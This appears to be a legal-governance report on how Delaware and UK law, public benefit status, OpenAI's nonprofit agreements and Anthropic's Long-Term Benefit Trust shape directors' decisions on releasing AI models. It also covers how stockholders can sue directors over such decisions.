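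A pension fund that owned stock in the bank sued in 2023. The Court of Chancery ruled in February 2024 that these terms conflicted with section 141(a), which allows a charter to limit the board's authority but does not mention private contracts. Many other companies had similar agreements, and the legislature acted within months. According to Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling*, Senate Bill 313 added section 122(18), which lets a company make such contracts with current or prospective stockholders. The company may agree:

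- not to take a specified action;
- to obtain someone's approval before taking it;
- to take it, or to have the board or a stockholder do so.

The board must get something in return, though it decides how much is enough. A term cannot be enforced against the company if it contradicts the charter, or if Delaware law would forbid it even in a charter.

In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling because the fund had waited nearly nine years to sue. *How Del. High Court's Moelis Reversal Fits Into DExit Debate* (Rappaport, Lindemuth and Shapiro, 2026) explains that the court considered the terms voidable rather than void from the start, meaning that a stockholder who objected in time could have had them cancelled. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the terms were valid.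 For new agreements, section 122(18) has made that question much less important.

An investor in an AI developer could therefore ask for a veto over any launch delay, or for a promise to launch by a certain date. If the company broke a valid promise, the investor would have the usual remedies for breach of contract. But according to the legislature's summary of the 2024 bill, directors' fiduciary duties still applied. If a board promised a June launch and learned in May that a safeguard had failed, it would still have to consider breaking the contract and paying the investor.

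### A separate duty in the United Kingdom

Under section 173 of the *Companies Act 2006*, a director "must exercise independent judgment". A director does not breach this duty by acting under an agreement the company has properly made that restricts its directors' future discretion, or by acting in a way the company's constitution authorises. A UK developer could therefore bind itself to a launch date much as a Delaware company could, although its directors would still owe their other duties when they made the agreement and when they carried it out.

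The official *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* say that directors must not subordinate their powers to the will of others, but may take advice, and may delegate if the company's constitution allows it. *Oscars 2026*, a guide to the duties by the law firm RPC, says that a director must not give in to pressure from shareholders, colleagues or advisers without using her own judgment, but can follow advice if she decides for herself that it is right.

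Under section 173, a UK director who rubber-stamps the founder's decisions breaches her duty even if nobody has a conflict of interest. In Delaware, a stockholder challenging the same conduct would probably have to argue that she was grossly negligent or acted in bad faith. Rubber-stamping is hard to prove in either place, because a director who always votes with the founder may simply agree with him.

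### Directors who are hard to classify

A director who owns a lot of the developer's stock usually has no conflict of interest. If she owns $500 million of shares and a delay would cut the price by 5%, waiting would cost her $25 million. But every other stockholder would lose the same proportion, and Delaware judges generally regard stock as giving directors the same interests as investors. *Ayers v. Foley* cites a 2025 ruling that a plaintiff who claims stock is a large part of a director's wealth must give figures. Her position would be different if she had arranged to sell her shares next week, because she would gain from a brief rise in the price and avoid the losses if the model later failed.

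The law treats directors elected by a founder as independent unless a stockholder can show more than the founder's support. Under SB 21, an interested person's nomination of a director, or vote for her, is not in itself evidence that she lacks independence. Lin (2021), in *Beyond Beholden*, argues that the law focuses too much on directors' gratitude and fear of retaliation, and overlooks their hope of future rewards from a controlling stockholder. For example, a founder with several companies can offer a cooperative director another board seat. A stockholder would have trouble proving that a director hoped for such a reward before the founder had offered one, and the 2025 presumption makes this harder.

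Directors who cannot check the chief executive's technical opinion may rely on it in good faith, as they may under the duty of care. Their inability to check it does not by itself make them beholden to him. A director's independence is in question, however, if she follows him because he is the founder or because disagreeing would be unpleasant.

The law is less settled on whether directors may rely on an AI system's assessment. Delaware requires every director to be a natural person, so a model cannot sit on the board. Section 141(e), which protects directors who rely on company records, staff and outside experts, does not mention software. If the head of safety checks a model's assessment and presents it as part of his own report, the directors can probably rely on him. A director who asked a chatbot whether to approve the release and voted as it suggested would have a much weaker claim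 to protection. WilmerHale warns that uncritical reliance on AI output may raise questions in the UK under section 173 as well as the duty of care, including when directors use the tools themselves. This warning seems especially relevant to a developer that uses its own model to assess whether the next one is safe to sell.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled the business, and investors did not elect them. Four of the six directors voted to remove Altman as chief executive and from the board, and to remove Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman. O'Brien (2023), in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, reports that they announced the decision on 17 November 2023, after a review of how candid Altman had been with the board. Brockman resigned from the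 company the same day.

The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they could not make employees stay. GeekWire reports a backlash from employees and from Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and partner. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. On 21 November the board agreed to bring Altman back. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on with two new members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

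In December a committee of the new board hired WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary of its findings, in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had accurately stated its reasons for removing Altman, and that it had acted because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm concluded that the directors had "acted within [their] broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that they had not expected to destabilise the company.

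Those findings support the view that the board was independent but lacked power. The directors dismissed a popular founder whom the company's main investor supported. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) reports that Taylor, who chaired the new board, said the review had concluded that the previous board acted in good faith. On this reading, the board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but employees and investors could reverse the decision within days, and a more careful investigation would have made little difference.

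The events also support the view that OpenAI's board failed because of its poor process. Before dismissing a chief executive with such loyal staff, the directors could have gathered a fuller record, prepared an explanation and sounded out the people whose support they needed. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who removed Altman, later complained that the board had not heard about ChatGPT's launch beforehand. She also said that the four had kept their plans secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. Secrecy may have been necessary, but it does not explain why the directors had so little to tell employees once the dismissal was public.

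The two readings are compatible. The directors seem to have passed Delaware's tests of independence, which do not require a board to give a chief executive a hearing before dismissing him, but they prepared poorly for a decision of that size. No one can know whether better preparation would have kept enough employees on their side. WilmerHale's client was a committee of the board that took over when Altman returned, which is a reason for some caution about the summary, although its findings on the old board's discretion and honesty were not favorable to him.

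The decision to reinstate Altman was not necessarily a failure of independence either. Directors may give in to pressure if they honestly conclude that resisting it would do the company more harm. Any responsible board would have had to consider that nearly all of OpenAI's staff would probably leave.

### Seven votes on the ten-day release

Suppose the hypothetical developer is listed, and its founder is chief executive and holds most of the shareholder votes. All seven directors vote to release in ten days.

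| Director | Connection | Likely position in Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Receives a $20 million bonus if the model ships this quarter | Has a personal stake in releasing early |
| Fund manager | Has much of her wealth in the rival's stock | Has a personal stake in delay |
| Consultant | Earns most of her income from the founder's private company | Not independent of the chief executive |
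| Retired banker | Owns $500 million of the developer's stock | Independent |
| Professor | Holds her seat because of the founder's votes | Independent |
| Former regulator | None | Independent |
| Software engineer | None | Independent |

Four of the seven directors are independent, so the business judgment rule would normally protect the decision if they were properly informed and acted in good faith. But if the banker had borrowed heavily from the founder to buy her shares, a judge might find that the board lacked an independent majority and ask it to prove that the decision was fair. Judges usually apply that test to mergers, pay and other deals, where they can examine the price. It is unclear how they would apply it to a product launch.

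The board could reduce the risk by giving the decision to a committee of the professor, the regulator and the engineer. The chief executive would present his case and leave before the committee heard from the head of safety and perhaps an outside expert. SB 21 protects some conflicted transactions that such a committee approves. SB 21 may not cover a launch, but a judge would probably still give weight to the committee's decision.

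The founder could threaten to use his votes to replace the committee's members. Delaware law allows holders of a majority of the votes to remove directors without giving a reason, unless the charter or the structure of the board prevents it. But the founder cannot order the members to approve the release, and a director who voted for it only to keep her seat would not be deciding on the merits.

A founder might say that he and 200 researchers will resign if the board delays a launch by eight weeks to finish testing. The committee deciding on the launch can take that possible loss into account, as OpenAI's directors could in 2023, but it should first find out how many of the researchers would leave and whether the company could persuade them to stay. It should also ask whether losing them would be worse than releasing the model with the tests unfinished. If it approves the launch without considering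 any of this, the founder has in effect made the decision himself.

If the developer were a UK company, each director would have to exercise her own judgment, even if most of the board were independent. The consultant would therefore breach section 173 if she voted for the early date simply because the founder had told her to.

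## Whose interests count: stockholders, public benefit and company mission

Delaware law requires directors of an ordinary company to try to increase its value for the stockholders, but lets them choose how and over how many years. They can therefore nearly always delay a release if they have a business reason. The hypothetical developer's chief executive would be overstating the law by telling the directors that they must release early because it will make more money and the company belongs to its stockholders. Directors of OpenAI and Anthropic have more freedom to wait because both companies must also consider the public. On safety questions, OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider stockholders' profits.

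### What an ordinary company is for

In 2008 the classified-advertising website Craigslist had three stockholders: its founder, Craig Newmark, its chief executive, James Buckmaster, and eBay, which owned about 28%. Craigslist charged for very few of its listings, and Newmark and Buckmaster wanted to keep it that way. After eBay started a competing site, they used their control of the board to adopt a rights plan, a defence that would have heavily diluted eBay's stake if eBay had bought more shares. They said they were protecting Craigslist's culture of community service from whoever might own the company after their deaths.

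Chancellor William Chandler cancelled the plan in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). He wrote that directors who choose to run a for-profit company must promote its value for the benefit of its stockholders: "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." He could not accept a defence whose admitted aim was to avoid maximising that value.

The ruling is narrower than it sounds. eBay had challenged the defensive measures, not the free listings, and Chandler did not tell Craigslist to charge more. He also reviewed the rights plan more strictly than he would an ordinary business decision, because directors who adopt such a plan may be protecting their own control. A product launch involves no rival bidder or threatened stockholder, so the business judgment rule would normally apply.

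### Why the board may wait

Delaware law lets directors favor long-term profits over short-term ones. In 1989 Paramount offered $200 a share in cash for Time, the magazine publisher, whose board preferred to combine with Warner. Many of Time's stockholders would have liked the cash, but in *Paramount v. Time* (1989) the Delaware Supreme Court let the board proceed with the Warner deal. It held that directors need not give up a considered long-term plan for a short-term gain unless the plan clearly has no basis. The main exception is a sale of control, when directors must seek the best price available.

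A board has business reasons to finish safety tests before release. A dangerous failure could drive away customers, bring lawsuits, provoke regulation and make it harder to hire researchers. Under the business judgment rule, the directors need only rationally believe that waiting would serve the company. They do not have to prove that these risks outweigh the lost sales.

The same rule protects an informed decision to release early. A board pursuing stockholder value may therefore wait, but it does not have to. Directors must wait if a law forbids the release, if they have not yet read the important information available to them, or if the company has bound itself to finish the tests. They would almost never have a duty to release early.

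An ordinary company's directors can still get into trouble by being too candid about their motives. If they record that waiting will cost stockholders a great deal, bring the company no benefit and protect only strangers, a stockholder could cite that as evidence of bad faith, as the Disney ruling defined it. A similar admission hurt Newmark and Buckmaster. A well-advised board would rarely make such an admission, and would rarely need to, because a company that sells AI models has an obvious interest in people trusting them.

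UK law reaches a similar result more explicitly. Under section 172 of the Companies Act 2006, a director must act in the way she considers, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members (its shareholders). She must have regard to, among other things, the long-term consequences, the company's reputation, its employees and the effect on the community. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers companies that adopt AI rather than develop it, compares four kinds of statute in common-law countries, from those that put shareholders first to those that give more weight to employees and others. It also notes that people rarely enforce the duty to act in a company's best interests. A UK director who ignored public safety would have failed to consider something the statute lists, but the public could not sue her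 for it. A UK company can also adopt purposes other than its members' benefit, and its directors must then pursue them.

### Public benefit corporations

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013 for founders who wanted to pursue a social aim without the risk that Craigslist's directors ran. Section 362 of the General Corporation Law requires such a company to name at least one public benefit in its charter. Section 365 requires its directors to balance three things:

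- the stockholders' pecuniary interests;
- the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct;
- the public benefit named in the charter.

The public benefit in Anthropic's charter is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity. Both are broad enough to justify delaying a release, or releasing early if the directors expect that to do more good than harm.

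The statute does not weight or rank the three interests. Under section 365(b), a director satisfies her duties if her balancing decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Few decisions would fail this test, which is close to the business judgment rule. A board could give stockholders' profits most of the weight and still pass, provided it had considered the other two interests. Public benefit status lets directors be more open about their reasons. They may write in the minutes that delaying a release will cost stockholders money and that they are doing it to protect other people.

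Under section 365(b), directors also owe no duty to a member of the public based on that person's interest in the public benefit or the company's conduct. A hospital attacked with the help of an AI model might sue the company but could not sue its directors for balancing the hospital's safety badly against profit.

Only stockholders can enforce the balance, and section 367 requires them to own together at least 2% of the company's shares. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, that is about 24,100 shares. OpenAI is not listed, so the 2% rule applies, and 2% was worth around $10 billion at the valuation used in its October 2025 reorganisation. The few investors who own that much are unlikely to sue the directors for favouring profit over the public benefit.

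Stockholders who qualify to sue can expect little in damages. If the directors had no conflict of interest, section 365(c) prevents a court from treating a failure to balance as disloyal or in bad faith, unless the charter provides otherwise. An ordinary exculpation clause therefore covers it. Section 366 requires the company to report to stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. A board that had never discussed the benefit would find this report hard to write, but the statute sets no penalty for reporting little progress.

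Anthropic thought public benefit status too weak on its own. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this status makes it "legally permissible" for directors to weigh the public interest, but does not make them accountable to anyone besides stockholders or give them a reason to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic have each tried to add that accountability by giving control of the board to a body that is not supposed to pursue profit.

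### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015 and later developed a business under it. Its plan to reorganise that business put the charity's assets at stake, so the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, could have gone to court to stop the plan, but they negotiated instead. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Rob Bonta's office investigated for a year and a half and won concessions on safety, the use of charitable assets and keeping the company in California, which Bonta recorded in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set similar conditions in a statement that she would not object.

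The reorganisation left the charity, the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the company's stock. The company had to adopt the Foundation's mission as its own. The agreements also go well beyond Delaware's statute by requiring the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not the stockholders' financial interests or any other interest.

This is the strictest duty that directors of any large American developer are known to have, but it leaves three difficulties. The first is that somebody has to decide what counts as a safety issue. The chief executive could put the launch date on the agenda as a commercial question and the test results as a separate safety question. Separating them would be hard to defend if the safety team had asked for a delay, but easier if the danger were less obvious.

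A director could also use the mission to justify pursuing profit. She could argue that OpenAI needs revenue to pay for safety research, or that a less careful rival will shape the technology if OpenAI falls behind. The rule seems to allow her to treat profit as a means of benefiting humanity if she honestly believes it is one. A judge would have trouble telling that belief from ordinary commercial ambition.

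The remaining difficulty is that section 365 requires directors to balance three interests, while the agreements require them to ignore one of the three on some questions. OpenAI could reply that stockholders accepted this when they invested, and that the company strikes the required balance across its business as a whole rather than in each decision. This seems reasonable, and the statute's weak test would help, but the argument has not yet faced a serious challenge in court.

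The Safety and Security Committee, now a committee of the Foundation's board, is a separate safeguard. Under the agreements, it can order the company to reduce a model's risks, including by halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chaired the committee at the time of the reorganisation, sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he had the right to observe the company's board meetings. He could therefore object to a release without having voted on the company's sales targets.

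In October 2025, almost all the Foundation's other directors also sat on the company's board. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, who were not on the company's board. That still allows a large overlap. Directors who have approved a release for the company may be slow to overrule that decision at the charity, and the committee's power is most useful before the launch date becomes public.

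Stockholders have little reason to enforce a rule that puts their own profits last, so enforcement falls mainly to the attorneys general. Bonta showed that he was willing to take OpenAI to court when he sued it in November 2026, although on other grounds.

### Charity law and Musk's trial

The Foundation's directors have a duty that the company's stockholders cannot waive, because a charity has no owners. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a case about a family foundation, the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control a charitable corporation have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets. When the Foundation's directors choose the company's directors or decide whether to stop a release, they have to ask what serves the mission, and the value of the Foundation's stock matters only as money the charity can spend.

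The public benefits from a charity, but an ordinary member of the public usually lacks standing (the legal right to bring a claim) to enforce this duty. California law gives that right to the attorney general, the charity's own directors and officers, and a few others with a particular interest in its assets.

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued as a donor. His case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026 with two main claims. He alleged breach of a charitable trust, arguing that he had given the money for a nonprofit that would develop AI for the public and that OpenAI's leaders had used it to build a private business. He also alleged unjust enrichment, arguing that they should not keep their gains. He accused Microsoft of helping with the breach, and his lawyers put the wrongful gains at up to $134 billion.

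OpenAI argued that Musk had no standing to sue, partly because much of his money had reached it through intermediaries such as charitable funds. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument before the trial. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late. The judge adopted the finding and ruled for OpenAI.

The result therefore did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had followed the charity's mission, and the case did not concern whether any particular model was safe to release. It suggests that private enforcement of a charity's mission is unreliable, since even a founder who had given tens of millions of dollars could lose for suing too late. Bonta had declined to join Musk's suit, but an attorney general in California generally has ten years to act, much longer than a donor has.

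### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's directors have to balance the three statutory interests even on safety questions. The company's safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board through its single Class T share. Trust-appointed directors became a majority on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined, according to a company announcement quoted by Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor.

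In October 2026 the trust had four trustees and one vacancy. Its chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity. The others were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so a profitable launch does not make them richer, but they cannot order a delay. Anthropic's share-offering document, the S-1, states that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

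The directors the trust elects do not work for it and must use their own judgment, even if the trustees have stated a preference. They may also have little say over a particular launch, because management usually makes the final decision.

The co-founders hold 50.1% of the general vote through a single Class F share owned by their company, the Founder LLC. The percentage does not shrink when Anthropic sells new shares. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If most of them cannot agree, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. Lichtenberg adds that the share disappears once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. While the share exists, Class A investors generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote", according to Anthropic.

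The founders thus have wide freedom to accept lower profits for the sake of safety, and just as much to put profits ahead of safety. Anthropic warns investors that the interests of the trust, the Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from their own, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The founders also have a lot of money at stake. Dario Amodei's roughly 245 million shares were worth about $20 billion at the offering price, although all seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

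### How others can change or overrule the trust

The trust's independence depends on how easily others can take its power away. When Anthropic set it up in 2023, stockholders could amend its terms with the trustees' agreement, or without it by a large enough majority vote. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) calls the second route a "failsafe" that protects stockholders against the trustees. The required majority grows over time because the commitment is meant to become firmer as the technology becomes more powerful.

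Critics saw the failsafe as the structure's main weakness. Before the S-1 appeared, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked, because they could apparently overrule or abolish it and the company had not published the details.

The S-1 addresses part of this criticism. Public investors now have too few votes to overrule the trust by themselves, and Amazon and Google mostly hold non-voting stock. But Mowshowitz, who analyzed the document closely in his thezvi newsletter, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on certain protections. He says employees hold these shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. The people best able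 to weaken the trust are therefore the company's leaders and staff, who know most about the models' dangers but also gain most directly from the company's success.

The balance will shift if the founders leave. The Class E shares expire with the Class F share, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on. According to KSL, the board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would make it harder for an outsider to take control quickly. If the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions in Anthropic's rules on its public benefit purpose. But they would answer to the new holder, and the legal test for balancing interests is weak.

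### Can these structures resist commercial pressure?

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, doubted that directors shielded from stockholders could reliably put a company's mission ahead of profit. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), written after OpenAI's board dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman, he argued that employees who own stock and partners who supply money and computing power can also press for profit, and that the company cannot operate without them.

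OpenAI's history supports him, since employees and Microsoft had no vote on Altman's dismissal but still helped to reverse it. Amazon and Google have similar leverage over Anthropic. Each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, according to The Tech Portal, and both sell Anthropic computing power. The S-1 shows commitments of $111 billion to Google's cloud business and $110 billion to Amazon's. Anthropic must pay these whether or not it uses the capacity, so it would still owe the money if its board delayed a model.

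Anthropic's case is that it has told investors what to expect. It warned them that its public benefit purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at a cost to near-term shareholder value (NDTV Profit). On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that models were safe, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). These statements would make it very hard for investors to claim that a delay had betrayed them. They do not oblige the board to delay a release, although investors might claim that the company had misled them if it rushed one.

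Mowshowitz is less impressed, and thinks the S-1 plays down both the dangers and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He also points out that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to speed up its own research. Anthropic's directors have good legal protection if they resist that argument, but they may still believe it.

### The ten-day release under three duties

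Suppose the hypothetical developer's directors receive three honest estimates. Waiting for the tests would cost the company $1 billion in lost sales. It would save the company an expected $400 million by catching faults before release, and spare other people an expected $3 billion of harm that the company would never have to pay for. The right decision depends partly on which of these figures the directors may count.

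| | Ordinary corporation | Public benefit corporation | Mission only, as at OpenAI on safety issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What directors may count | The $1 billion, the $400 million and any longer-term effect on the company | All three figures | The $3 billion and anything else that affects the mission |
| Releasing in ten days | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed only if they honestly believe it serves the mission better |
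| Waiting eight weeks | Allowed if they see a further benefit to the company | Allowed, even at a loss to stockholders | Required if they conclude that it serves the mission better |

At an ordinary corporation, stockholders would be an estimated $600 million worse off if the board waits. The directors can still wait if they think a reputation for careful testing will bring in at least that much in later years. Nobody could prove them wrong, and a judge would not second-guess them. But they should not vote to wait solely because of the $3 billion, since that would be a gift to outsiders at the stockholders' expense.

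A public benefit corporation's directors can cite the $3 billion as their reason and say openly that stockholders will lose $600 million. They can also release in ten days if they considered the harm to others and decided that customers' need for the model and the lost sales together mattered more. Many people would find that decision callous, but a judge would be unlikely to say that no person of sound judgment could have made it.

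Under OpenAI's rule, the directors may not count the $1 billion as a loss to stockholders. The chief executive could still argue that the company needs the money for safety research, or that the rival's model is more dangerous and customers should have an alternative. The directors would have to test those claims like any others, by asking how much of the money would go to research and what anyone knows about the rival's safeguards. If they still approved the release, the Safety and Security Committee could halt it.

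If the developer were organised like Anthropic, the trustees could replace the directors they had elected, though they could not halt the release themselves. The new majority could then dismiss the chief executive or order him to delay the release. The trustees would have ten days to hear about the dispute, find people willing to serve and elect them, and the new directors would have to read the test results before they voted.

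## Suits by stockholders and investors

Directors owe their duties to the company, so the company is normally the one to sue when they breach them. Because boards seldom sue their own members, Delaware also lets stockholders bring derivative suits, in which any recovery goes to the company. Stockholders can sue on their own account only if the directors harmed them directly, for instance by denying them a vote. They cannot do so over a fall in the share price after a disastrous release, because they lost money only through the harm to the company.

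### Standing and the demand for records

To sue, a stockholder must have owned stock at the time of the conduct she challenges and must keep it until the case ends. Someone who first bought Anthropic shares on the day of the listing could not sue over a release the board approved a month earlier. Delaware sets no minimum holding for an oversight claim. The 2% threshold for public benefit corporations applies to suits over how directors balance interests, but probably not to a claim that they ignored lawbreaking.

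A stockholder's complaint has to contain specific facts, and she must find them before a judge will order the company to disclose anything. Section 220 of the General Corporation Law lets her demand certain records before she sues. She needs a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, and a "credible basis" for suspecting it. Curiosity or disagreement with a board's decision is not enough, according to Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025). A published report that the company's agents had broken into another firm's servers would probably be enough.

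Judges gradually let stockholders see more company records. By 2025, stockholders could sometimes get emails and text messages going back many years, as Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) describes. The stockholders who sued Boeing's board over the 737 Max had more than 600,000 pages of company documents.

SB 21, the 2025 law that also made directors' independence harder to challenge, narrowed stockholders' right to inspect a company's books and records. The new limits took effect on 25 March 2025 and apply retroactively, except to demands made on or before 17 February 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2025). "Books and records" now means a fixed list of formal documents, including the charter, board and committee minutes, papers that directors received in connection with action they took, and directors' independence questionnaires. The Harvard Law School Forum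 on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025) notes that informal emails are not on the list. Mondaq's *Delaware's New DGCL Section 220 Amendments* adds that stockholders must describe what they want "with reasonable particularity".

A stockholder who seeks records beyond those the statute defines as books and records must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the particular documents are necessary and essential, according to Wyrick Robbins' *Amendment of Section 220 of the Delaware General Corporate Law*. If a company keeps no minutes, a judge can order it to produce the nearest equivalent, so a board gains little by writing nothing down.

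These limits matter at an AI developer because the earliest signs of trouble often appear in engineers' messages and test logs. Even formal documents may be hard to get. Anthropic's directors usually receive a Risk Report after management has approved a deployment. If the directors took no action on it, the company could argue that the report is not on the list, although the minutes of any discussion would be. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, so a stockholder in the company might have trouble obtaining its minutes.

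The narrower list makes minutes more important to both sides. *Operational AI Washing* (Coleman, King and Janvier, 2026) compares two ways of recording the same meeting. Minutes that record only that the technology chief gave an update and nobody acted do not protect the directors. They are good evidence of oversight if they record the directors' questions, a request for written answers within 30 days and a date for a follow-up. A company can also insist that the stockholder treat everything it hands over as part of her complaint, which stops her from quoting only the damaging pages.

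### The challenge to SB 21

Thomas Rutledge, a stockholder in the power company Clearway Energy, challenged SB 21 six weeks after the governor signed it. He claimed that Clearway had overpaid its majority stockholder for an asset related to an Idaho wind project. SB 21 prevents a court from awarding damages or other relief over such a deal if the company followed certain approval steps. Rutledge argued that this took away powers that Delaware's constitution gives the Court of Chancery. He also argued that applying the law to past deals abolished claims that stockholders already had.

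The plaintiff lost on both points in the Delaware Supreme Court's *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026). The court presumes that a statute is constitutional unless its invalidity is "beyond doubt". Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) reports that the justices compared SB 21 with the statute that allows exculpation clauses. The Court of Chancery still hears the claims, but it applies rules the legislature has chosen.

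The new limits on records were not part of the case, so the Delaware Supreme Court has not ruled on them. They remain in force, and anyone who challenged them would face the same presumption.

### Why the board gets the first decision

A claim against the directors belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to sue. A stockholder can make a demand, meaning a request that the board sue, but the business judgment rule usually protects a refusal. Most stockholders therefore make no demand and try to persuade a judge that one would have been futile.

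The current test for futility comes from a case about Facebook. In 2016 its board approved a plan to issue non-voting stock so that Mark Zuckerberg could give away shares without losing control. Facebook dropped the plan after stockholders sued, by which time the dispute had cost it about $90 million in fees for its own lawyers and theirs. A pension fund then brought a derivative suit to recover the money from the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal of that suit in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021), and told judges to ask three questions about each director:

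- Did she receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
- Does she face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
- Does she lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such a likelihood?

The stockholder can go ahead without a demand if the answer to at least one question is yes for at least half the directors. On Anthropic's seven-member board she would need four, including at least one whom the trust elected. The judge considers the board as it stands when the stockholder sues, so the test is harder to meet if new directors have joined since the incident.

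A stockholder gains little by showing that the board approved a release carelessly. The court held in the Facebook case that a director does not face a substantial likelihood of liability on a claim that an exculpation clause covers. She therefore has to allege facts suggesting that enough directors acted in bad faith, or were too close to someone who did.

Most oversight claims fail on a motion to dismiss. *The Public and Private Faces of Derivative Lawsuits*, by Robert Thompson and Randall Thomas (2004), covers suits that stockholders filed in Delaware in 1999 and 2000. About 30% of the derivative suits produced some relief for the company or its stockholders, and most of the others were quickly dismissed. These figures include all kinds of derivative claims and predate the modern oversight test. Oversight claims probably produce relief less often, because the stockholder has to show what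 the directors knew.

### Committees and settlements

If the claim survives, the board can still try to end it by appointing a special litigation committee. Its members are directors with no stake in the case, often new to the board. They investigate and decide whether the suit is in the company's interest. Under *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981), a committee that wants the suit dismissed has to prove that it was independent, acted in good faith and investigated reasonably. The judge may then also apply her own business judgment, which Delaware judges otherwise avoid. Some committees let the suit go ahead, as Oracle's did when stockholders sued Larry Ellison over the company's purchase of another software company. Ellison won at trial.

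Most suits that get this far settle, and a judge has to approve the terms. Boeing's directors settled the 737 Max claims for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with aviation safety experience. Meta's stockholders sought more than $8 billion from its current and former leaders over privacy failures. The defendants settled for $190 million, about 2.4% of that sum, on the second day of the trial in July 2025. Insurers apparently paid the settlement.

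A settlement can also bring the company reforms instead of money. Investors sued Alphabet's leaders over alleged monopolistic practices by Google. Alphabet's *Notice of Pendency and Proposed Settlement of Derivative Action* lists Larry Page, Sergey Brin and Sundar Pichai among the defendants. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025) reports that the case ended in October 2025 with compliance reforms worth $500 million, which the court will continue to supervise.

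Before approving the Alphabet settlement, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California asked how much the company had already planned to spend on compliance over the next ten years and which of the reforms it had already adopted (*Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing*, 2025). She also noted that the complaint accused the board of ignoring red flags, while the settlement seemed designed to make sure that red flags reached it. An AI developer that tried to settle an oversight suit by promising more safety reports could expect the same questions.

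### Who pays

Insurers pay in these cases partly because the company is not allowed to. Section 145 of the General Corporation Law lets a company indemnify its directors, or cover their costs from a lawsuit. If an outsider sues, the company may pay a director's legal fees and any judgment or settlement, provided she acted in good faith. In a derivative suit, it may generally pay only her legal fees, because the settlement is paid to the company itself.

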